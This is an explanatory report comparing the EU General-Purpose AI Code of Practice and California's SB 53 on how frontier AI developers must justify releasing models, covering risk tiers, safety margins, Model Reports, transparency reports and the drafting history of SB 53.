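# Legal duties to justify releasing frontier AI models under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

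## The two laws and the documents they call for

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that release them have had legal duties concerning the most severe risks since August 2025 in the European Union and since January 2026 in California. These duties include recording what the company thinks the risks are and what it did about them. In the EU, companies that follow a voluntary code of practice send this record mainly to a regulator. A California statute known as SB 53 requires companies to publish it on their websites.

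When training ends, a developer tests the model for abilities that could do serious harm. Testers may ask it virology questions or tell it to break into a simulated network. They may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people manage a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, which developers call elicitation, because a half-hearted test can make a capable model look harmless. Next, the developer adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft. Finally, the developer makes the release decision, which is whether to make the model available to people outside the company.

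Test results don't settle whether a company should release a model. Suppose a model helps novices complete two thirds of a dangerous procedure. One company might release it, arguing that the missing third is the hard part and that its filters stop most attempts. Another might hold it back on the same result, because testers who tried harder could have got further. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which argument the company relied on, or whether it had one. Most outsiders also can't repeat the test, because they have no access to the model before release and usually get a version with the safeguards switched on afterwards.

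For years, developers could choose whether to give their reasons for releasing a model. The larger ones published safety frameworks, standing documents in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. In the findings that open *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature credited the major developers with making such frameworks an industry practice, but found that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

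### The European side: Article 55 and the Code

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 55 places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that puts the model on the market. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises them, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure. The four duties do not specify what makes an assessment good enough, and none explicitly requires a company to explain a release.

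The Act's definition of systemic risk, which SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, has two requirements. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, so it could cover a wide range of risks.

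The Code of Practice turns these general duties into steps for companies. It came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of that chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lay out a cycle in which the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may go ahead only once it has found the risks acceptable, and it must give the AI Office its justification for that finding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a company must also go through the cycle before significantly updating an existing model.

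The Act treats a model as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless its provider can show otherwise. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the obligations for such models, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or consider measures other than computing power.

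#### What signing does and does not do

As the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows, the Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to companies that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical norm that a standards body writes at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Commentators sometimes wrongly write that following a code of practice gives a company the presumption, as LexisNexis did when the first draft of the Code appeared.

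Under a presumption, a company counts as compliant on whatever the standard covers until somebody shows that it isn't, whereas following a code only gives the company evidence for the Commission to weigh. The Code's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (Samwald et al.). So the Commission could find that a signatory breached Article 55 even if it kept every commitment in the chapter. A signatory that skips a measure breaks a commitment and weakens its defence, but the legal question still seems to be whether it broke the Act.

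The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool. Until the summer of 2026, the Commission could also have approved the Code by a formal act and given it "general validity within the Union", a power described in Recital 117 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the paragraph of Article 56 that dealt with this power. The Commission now assesses whether codes cover the obligations in the Act and publishes its view of their adequacy. The new paragraph contains no power to make a code generally valid, so the Code is, if anything, further from being law than it was when companies signed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and did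 not change Article 55.

#### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI is separate from this list because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to this report. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

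Meta declined to sign the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) and is still not listed as a signatory. Neither are Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three of the main Chinese developers. Not signing does not remove a developer's duties under Article 55. Non-signatories must demonstrate compliance some other way, and they lack what Reuters (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, called the legal certainty that signatories get. However, they have not promised to write the document in which signatories justify a release.

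Not all 21 signatories will write one of these documents. Many are small or specialised firms, and the safety chapter applies only to those with a model that carries systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows companies to sign the chapter even if they have no such model and no plans for one.

#### When the duties began

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date on. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the obligations for the first year. The AI Office could read what signatories filed during that time and ask questions, but could not compel answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office, before requests for information, access to models and recalls became possible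 on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### The Californian side: SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 with no grace year. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before signing it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first legislation on frontier AI safety in the United States.

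A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so further training can bring an older model over the threshold. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish some basic facts about a new model, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

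California's thresholds differ from the European ones. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act, but SB 53 does not cover it. A start-up with one very large model and little revenue could have to justify the model's release to the AI Office if it has signed the Code, while California requires it to publish little more than a release date, a list of intended uses and a way to contact the company.

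California's duty to publish arises when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers both selling access and putting the weights online for download. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so on a plain reading it also covers a release to a handful of paying partners. It does not cover giving the model to someone whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, or using it inside the company, however extensively. But large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use.

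"Catastrophic risk" is far narrower than the EU's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
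- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm that a model causes together with other software counts only if the model's own contribution was material.

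The single-incident condition excludes some large harms from California's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal modest sums, the losses might pass a billion dollars without coming from one incident, and a Californian developer would then have no catastrophic risk to write about. A European provider could hardly leave the same pattern out of its analysis without at least considering whether the harm was systemic.

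### Four documents and their readers

Most of what anyone can learn about a release decision comes from four kinds of document.

| Document | What it is | When it is due | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's standing rules for assessing severe risks and responding to them | In the EU, final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market; in California, always on the developer's website, with a review at least once a year | The AI Office, in unredacted form; in California, anyone |
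| Model Report | A signatory's account of one model, its risks and the reasons for going ahead | Before the model goes on the EU market | The AI Office |
| Transparency report | The disclosure that SB 53 requires for a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before deployment or at the same time | Anyone |
| System card | The developer's own description of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards | By custom, on release day | Researchers, customers, journalists |

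The safety framework is called a "Safety and Security Framework" in the Code and a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53, and neither text prohibits a company from writing one document for both. The Model Report's full name is the "Safety and Security Model Report". The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that signatories send to the AI Office, so outsiders may not be able to see it.

System cards are older than both regimes. Under SB 53, a developer can comply by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". It need not publish anything titled "transparency report", so someone looking for the Californian disclosure may have to find it inside a system card that also covers many other topics.

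Only the Californian duty is strictly statutory. SB 53 itself requires the transparency report, and a large frontier developer that deploys a new model without one breaks the law. In the EU, the binding text is Article 55, which does not mention a Model Report. Companies must produce that document, and the justification in it, only because they chose to sign the Code. California's obligation is legally stronger, but its document is less demanding. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, while the Code requires an argument that the risks are acceptable. Meta, which did not sign the Code, would still have to publish a transparency report in California for a new model above both compute thresholds. In the EU, it would have to satisfy the Commission that it had met Article 55, but it could choose any adequate means of doing so.

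## What the EU Code means by justifying acceptable risk

The Code of Practice contains no figure for how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory writes its own test into its safety framework and applies it to every model it wants to release. The Code sets out the duties in Measure 4.1 (the test), Measure 4.2 (the decision to go ahead) and Measure 7.2 (the explanation in the Model Report).

### Acceptance criteria and risk tiers

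A company first has to know which risks it is judging. The Code names four that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or democratic processes. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm might happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

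The framework must contain acceptance criteria, the rules the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, these criteria must include risk tiers. A tier is a level of capability, sometimes combined with the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk, and the company must be able to measure whether a model has reached it. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

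METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies that want to follow the Code. In the November 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the first tier for cyberattacks starts when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A company may release such a model only if it checks the identity of users who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitors for misuse, and protects the weights against most attackers. A second tier starts at 40 hours, and from there only highly vetted users get those abilities. A model that reaches a tier needs that tier's safeguards, and its risk may be acceptable once they are in place.

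At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer whose model has passed the top tier must therefore define a higher one and outline the safeguards that tier would require. Developers must also estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far.

Measurable tiers are hard to write. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, although the Code requires a tier for that risk and three others. In August 2025, METR's tier for models that speed up AI research started at machine-learning projects that take an expert 8 hours. In November, it started at projects that take 40 hours. METR offers these numbers only as illustrations, but a company could change its own threshold in the same way. Although it would not need the AI Office's consent, it would have to record in a changelog how and why it made the change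 and send the office the new version within five business days.

Finally, the company must justify why using these criteria ensures that the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. If a company sets its threshold at eight-hour hacking challenges, it must explain why a model that can complete seven-hour ones doesn't make serious attacks much easier. It must also consider a model that falls just below the threshold for several risks at once. As METR points out, the Code requires some method for judging the overall risk but doesn't prescribe one.

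### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires companies to build in a safety margin when they compare a test score with a tier. The margin must account for three sources of uncertainty. First, the model may improve after the test through further training or better tools. Second, the assessment may be inaccurate, either because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or because the company's similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. Third, users may circumvent or switch off the safeguards.

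The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no size or formula. METR's August 2025 template mostly restates the Code here and gives no figure either.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the margin. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can correct mistakes in dangerous laboratory procedures. In its framework, a risk tier starts at 60% on this test, and a model at that tier needs stronger safeguards than the developer now has. The model scores 48%. The developer adds 8 points because its testers may not have got the best out of the model, and 6 points for the improvement it expects over the next few months:

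48 + 8 + 6 = 62

The model counts as having reached the tier, so the risk is not acceptable without further safeguards. Now suppose the developer adds only 3 points for elicitation:

48 + 3 + 6 = 57

The model passes, and the developer can release it as it is.

The model, the test and the score are the same in both cases, so the release depends on whether the elicitation allowance is 3 or 8. With 6 points set aside for improvement, the model can be released if the allowance is below 6, but not if it is 6 or more. If the Model Report stated only that the model scored "below the threshold", this would be true in both cases, since 48 is less than 60, but readers would not see the allowance that decided the release.

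The result also depends on how the developer combines the allowances. If it treated them as independent errors, it could take the square root of the sum of their squares, as statisticians often do. Allowances of 8 and 6 would then come to 10, and the model would pass at 58%. The Code doesn't rule this out, but it would be hard to defend here, because weak elicitation pushes the score in only one direction and expected improvement isn't an error.

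Results from earlier models can help settle whether 3 or 8 is right. An allowance of 3 is too small if outside testers got scores 7 to 9 points higher than the developer's own staff did on its last three models, but it looks reasonable if the gap was never more than 2. The Code also requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could manage and to reflect the tools the model will probably have in use. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Adding a few points to the allowance would hardly make up for testing the model for an afternoon with a single prompt.

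The 48% in the example is the score of a model without safeguards, so the example leaves out the uncertainty about them. Once the developer adds filters and argues that they make the risk acceptable, it also has to allow for people getting past them. It must test the safeguards under attack, and the more its argument depends on them, the more thorough the tests must be.

### Going ahead or holding back

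Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if the model's risks are acceptable. It must also act before going further if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. It must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, "as necessary", hold the model back, restrict its release, or withdraw or recall one already released.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises this as a duty to restrict or refrain from deployment. That is a fair summary for an unreleased model, since the company can't release it until it judges the risks acceptable. For a model already on sale, the words "as necessary" give the company more discretion. It could argue that a better filter is enough and that it doesn't need to withdraw the model while it builds one.

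### What goes into the Model Report

Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", requires three things. The first is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin. On the natural reading of "details", the developer in the invented example that passed its model at 57% would have to disclose the 3 points for elicitation and explain where they came from. The Code does not state that the margin must be a number, and it may not be one if the company estimates the risk only in words.

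The report must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer in the example has a margin of 3 points, so the argument would fail if somebody got 54% out of the same model, because the 6 points allowed for improvement would bring the total to 60%. The developer could state that condition in its report, and anyone with access to the model and the test could check it. If it wrote instead that it would reconsider after "significant new evidence", nobody could tell when the condition had been met.

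Third, the company must explain how it made the decision, including whether outside actors, such as governments, had any input, and whether and how independent external evaluators influenced the result. Signatories must normally have such evaluators test the model before release. They can skip this testing if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then treat its absence as an additional uncertainty when they judge the risk. If evaluators took part, the company must explain in the report why it chose them and include any reports they have made available.

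An account of the decision should also identify who in the company made it. Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility for risk into four roles: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the system works. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published guidance on these roles. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which defines the roles and where it found the most need for clarification. A company can satisfy that measure by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The AI Office can compare this with the Model Report to see whether the person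 who checked the risk also had a launch date to meet. The guidance covers who is responsible for a risk but doesn't set how much risk they may accept.

#### The evidence beside the reasons

Measure 7.3 requires the evidence that the AI Office would need to check the justification. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baseline. It must give its risk estimates and compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk with safeguards in place. This comparison shows how much the argument depends on the safeguards. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, which is directly relevant to the allowance for improvement.

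For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the company from picking flattering ones. Samples can reveal problems that aren't visible in a score, such as a software fault that made the model fail a task it could have done. But five samples can easily miss such a fault. If it spoiled one run in ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five showed it (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance would fall to about half a percent. The company must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of the risk.

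A signatory may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must file an interim report with everything under Measure 7.2 and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. So for about three weeks after release, the office may have a justification without the test results that support it. Smaller companies may also reduce the level of detail in their reports as far as their size and capacity require.

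### When the justification runs out

A justification that was sound on release day can go out of date. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons. The most direct trigger is that one of the conditions it listed in advance has come true. Others include:

- the model's abilities have changed, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
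- people use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better testing methods have appeared, or new findings suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version. In all other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them after it becomes aware of the problem.

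Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if none of this has happened. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if they will release a more capable one within a month. The second exception could apply often because new models appear so frequently, although the new model would need its own report.

These updates give the list of conditions practical effect. The developer in the example that wrote down 54% would have to reopen its report as soon as it learned that an outsider had reached that score. A developer that wrote only "significant new evidence" could argue that the same result wasn't significant. The other triggers would still apply, but that developer would have much more room to decide whether they had been met.

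### Models no riskier than an earlier one

The Code lightens these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. It must meet three conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known differences between the models, or other reasonable grounds, that indicate a material increase in risk.

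A model that qualifies doesn't need external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified, the six-monthly updates aren't required either. The signatory also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for such a model, but it still has to write the report and explain there why the model meets the conditions.

This is sensible for a smaller or slightly revised version of a model the company has already assessed, because repeating months of testing on a model that can do less than its predecessor would be wasteful. But the reference model may have had little scrutiny. Any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can be the reference model, even if its developer never justified the release, as long as the company knows enough about it and there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks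 are unacceptable.

Small increases in capability can also add up. The Code allows a company to disregard minor increases that bring no material increase in risk. If each of five successive models scored 2 points higher than the one before, the last would score 10 points above the starting model, although no single step looked important. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes shifting baselines in general as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected. It is not entirely clear whether the Code permits such a chain. A newer reference model must have gone through the full assessment, but the text doesn't specify whether a model that skipped parts of it under this allowance qualifies. The safer reading is that it doesn't, and that each model should be compared with one that was fully assessed. If a reference model later loses its status, the company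 has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Does "acceptable" mean anything?

Companies judge risks by "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria" (Verfassungsblog, 2025), so one could argue that the duty to show that a risk is acceptable barely constrains them. A company that dislikes its test result could choose more convenient criteria for the next model.

In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit on risk, and manufacturers can argue only about whether their aircraft meet it. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code, points to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one plane. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major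 regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk for AI in measurable terms.

The Code's tiers don't fill this gap, because they mostly measure what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, which assess the likelihood and severity of harm and how much risk remains after safeguards. The Code does require an estimate of both likelihood and severity, but companies may give it entirely in words. Samwald and colleagues give "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an acceptable format. Two companies could therefore submit the same estimate for risks that differ by a factor of 20. For example, if a harm would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 10 lives if "unlikely" means 1% and 200 if it means 20%.

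A numerical threshold doesn't necessarily help either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the frameworks companies had published by autumn 2025 and found mainly qualitative thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but numerical ones at xAI. xAI's model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. But xAI had tied neither number to a particular threat or safeguard. The first number also measures how often the model refuses, not what it could do for somebody who got past the refusals. It would be measurable, as the Code requires, but it hardly seems to be a tier "defined in terms of model capabilities".

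Part of this looseness arose during drafting. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final Code had "stripped back" the detail on frameworks in favour of general principles, and suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a consensus among companies to fill the gap. Relying on that consensus is somewhat circular, because the Code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best, so an industry with low standards could set a low bar. In many places the Code does require the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but companies also do much of the research that determines it.

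Signatories choose their own criteria, but they have to set them out in a framework that the AI Office reads and justify why those criteria keep the risk acceptable. A signatory that sets a tier too high for any foreseeable model to reach has to defend that choice in writing. Papadatos sees the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because companies have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than at their discretion around the time of release. He also thinks that regulators would struggle to set limits for every risk while the field is so young. CSET judged that the chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices", which suggests that the duty has substance.

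The pre-commitment is weakened by the company's freedom to update its framework. The framework must be final no later than four weeks after the company notifies the Commission of the model under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, and no later than two weeks before release. After that, the company could still revise a tier once it knows which side the model falls on. The Code doesn't prohibit this, although the changelog would show the date and stated reason for a revision, so the AI Office could notice the pattern. Pre-commitment works properly only if the company fixes both the tier and the method for setting the margin before it sees the score. In the invented example, the margin matters as much as the tier, because the developer could leave its 60% line unchanged and still get the answer it wants by adding 3 points instead of 8.

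Critics writing after enforcement began also focus on choices like this. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify their criteria, give details of the margin and keep a record, available to the AI Office on request, of key decisions in their risk assessment. But she is right about when to stop testing. The Code requires a company to describe how it ran its evaluations and does not specifically require it to explain why it stopped when it did.

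*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, makes a related complaint. It concludes that providers still have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare. It recommends, among other things, that companies map each capability threshold to a named response. At present the framework needs only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier. A named response would make it harder for a company that reached a tier to decide afterwards that its existing filters were the safeguards it had described.

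The Code therefore requires developers to argue that the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set a limit they must stay under. The AI Office can reject a poor argument. The Code requires tiers and margins to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and signatories have agreed to interpret the whole chapter in light of that purpose. In the invented example, the office could ask why the developer chose 3 points when outsiders had found 8 points more in its previous model. But it can't point to a figure in the Code that the developer has exceeded.

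## What SB 53 asks developers to publish

Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires a signatory to justify its finding that a model's risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no explicit equivalent. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains the bill's publication duties, requires developers to publish a few facts about the model and large developers to add some summaries. Whether those summaries must include the reasons for a release is debatable. The answer depends on how three of the section's provisions are read together, and on how to interpret the removal of a clause about the developer's reasoning, which was in the bill in July 2025 but gone by mid-September.

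### Seven facts and four summaries

The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists seven items that every frontier developer must put in its transparency report:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
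- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer could write all seven items before running any safety tests. The last item, restrictions on use, is the closest to safety, since it would include any ban on using the model for weapons work. But these restrictions only cover how people may use the model, so a reader learns nothing from them about its capabilities.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

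- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

None of these is expressly a reason for releasing the model. The results come closest, but a finding that "the model stayed below our threshold" explains a release only if there is also a rule that models below the threshold may be released. A developer with such a rule would normally put it in its framework, which must describe how it defines thresholds and applies safeguards. But the section doesn't require the framework to specify which result would stop a release, and the section's text doesn't include the word "acceptable".

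The developer also has some control over when it must publish a new report. Its framework must describe how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need new disclosures, and the section doesn't set a test for this.

### The argument for an implied duty

Someone who wanted to find a duty to give reasons in this text could argue as follows:

1. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" (subdivision (a)(4)).
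2. The developer must comply with its framework (subdivision (a)).
3. The transparency report must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model (subdivision (c)(2)(D)).
4. So the report must summarise the review behind the release decision, and that means giving the grounds on which the reviewers decided.

Subdivision (a)(4) connects the evidence to the decision by treating review of the assessments as part of deciding whether to release. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" that review. The developer could therefore choose to write either "a committee of senior staff reviews test results and safeguards before every release" or "the committee may approve a release only after recording why the remaining risk is acceptable".

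The duty to comply is the strongest part of the argument. In July 2025 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, described the basis of the bill similarly: developers would write and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). But a developer has to follow only what it has written, so under the first of the two sample sentences it complies by holding the meeting.

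The weak point is the phrase "steps taken", because a step is something a developer does. "Our safety committee met on 3 March, reviewed the results and approved the release" summarises a step, and nothing in the text clearly requires the developer to add what persuaded the committee. The rest of the list makes this reading more likely, because the Legislature asked for both the activity and its outcome, in separate items, for risk assessments but only for the steps for everything else done under the framework.

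Another, simpler objection is that the drafters asked for reasons when they wanted them, and they didn't ask for any when a developer releases a model. The section uses the word "justification" in two places. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification for the change within 30 days, and a developer that redacts a document must describe the justification for the redaction.

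So the argument probably works only in a limited form. A large developer must at least report that it carried out the review its framework requires, and it must give reasons if the framework makes that a required step. If a company has promised a written justification for each release, it would struggle to defend a summary of that step that omits the justification. A company that has promised only a meeting could comply by reporting the meeting. The two companies would then owe the public different amounts of explanation for the same model because of what each chose to put in its framework.

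### How short a summary can be

SB 53 defines a dozen terms but not "summary", so it is unclear whether a developer could comply by publishing a single sentence, such as "We assessed the model under our framework and found no catastrophic risk."

The sentence probably isn't enough. It gives a result but only mentions that assessments exist, and a summary has to include some of their content. A reader should at least learn which risks the developer looked at and how. The sentence also leaves out third-party evaluators and the other steps.

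Four sentences might be enough to meet these requirements, though. In the earlier invented example, the model passed only because the developer allowed 3 points for weak elicitation instead of 8. That developer could report that it tested the model on correcting dangerous laboratory procedures, that the score was below its threshold, that an outside firm repeated the test, and that a committee reviewed the results before release. This would cover every item on the list without telling readers about the 3-point allowance.

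The law's purpose offers some support for requiring fuller summaries. The act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers, and summaries would hardly be standardised if each company could write any four sentences it chose. Committee staff also seem to have expected more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes a report with the results of risk assessments, the mitigation steps and evaluations of how well they work. A court could use the findings and the analysis to interpret an unclear word, but neither creates a duty by itself, and the act requires only summaries, which is less than the staff described.

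Subdivision (c)(3) lets a developer use a system card as its report, but the card must still contain the required information. Even a 200-page system card would fall short if it never mentioned third-party evaluators.

Subdivision (c)(4) makes it harder to argue that the summaries must be detailed. It encourages but expressly does not require developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". If the required summaries already had to match best practice, this encouragement would be largely pointless, so the legal minimum seems to be lower. Subdivision (c)(4) may concern only extra disclosures and leave open how full the four summaries must be. Even then, it is hard to argue that best practice defines an adequate summary when the same subdivision makes best practice optional.

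### The clause that disappeared

Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53 on 8 July 2025, six months after introducing the bill. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, they draw on the report of an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. That report recommended, among other things, transparency about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that this would clarify "how developers justify decisions around model safety".

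Under the bill's July text, if a deployment "would pose a catastrophic risk", the developer had to publish its reasoning for deploying, the process by which it reached the decision, and any limitations in the assessments it had used. It could reuse an earlier answer if its rationale hadn't materially changed. Committee staff described this clause in an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

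The condition at the start could have made the clause almost useless. A developer that concluded its model posed no catastrophic risk would not have had to give reasons, and few companies would release a model while saying that it posed one. The committee's amendments removed the condition, so developers would have had to explain every covered release. The amendments also added a duty to explain why the information from an assessment "leads to the stated results", which meant giving reasons for the risk finding as well as the release decision.

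#### What the Stanford analysis described

In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* credited the bill with requiring "reasoning behind deployment decisions". This was accurate at the time, because the committee's July amendments had put the explanation of results and the reasoning for release in subdivisions (c)(1)(A) and (c)(2)(A), which the analysis cites. The analysis also lists independent audits and a power for the Attorney General to update definitions, both of which were later dropped too.

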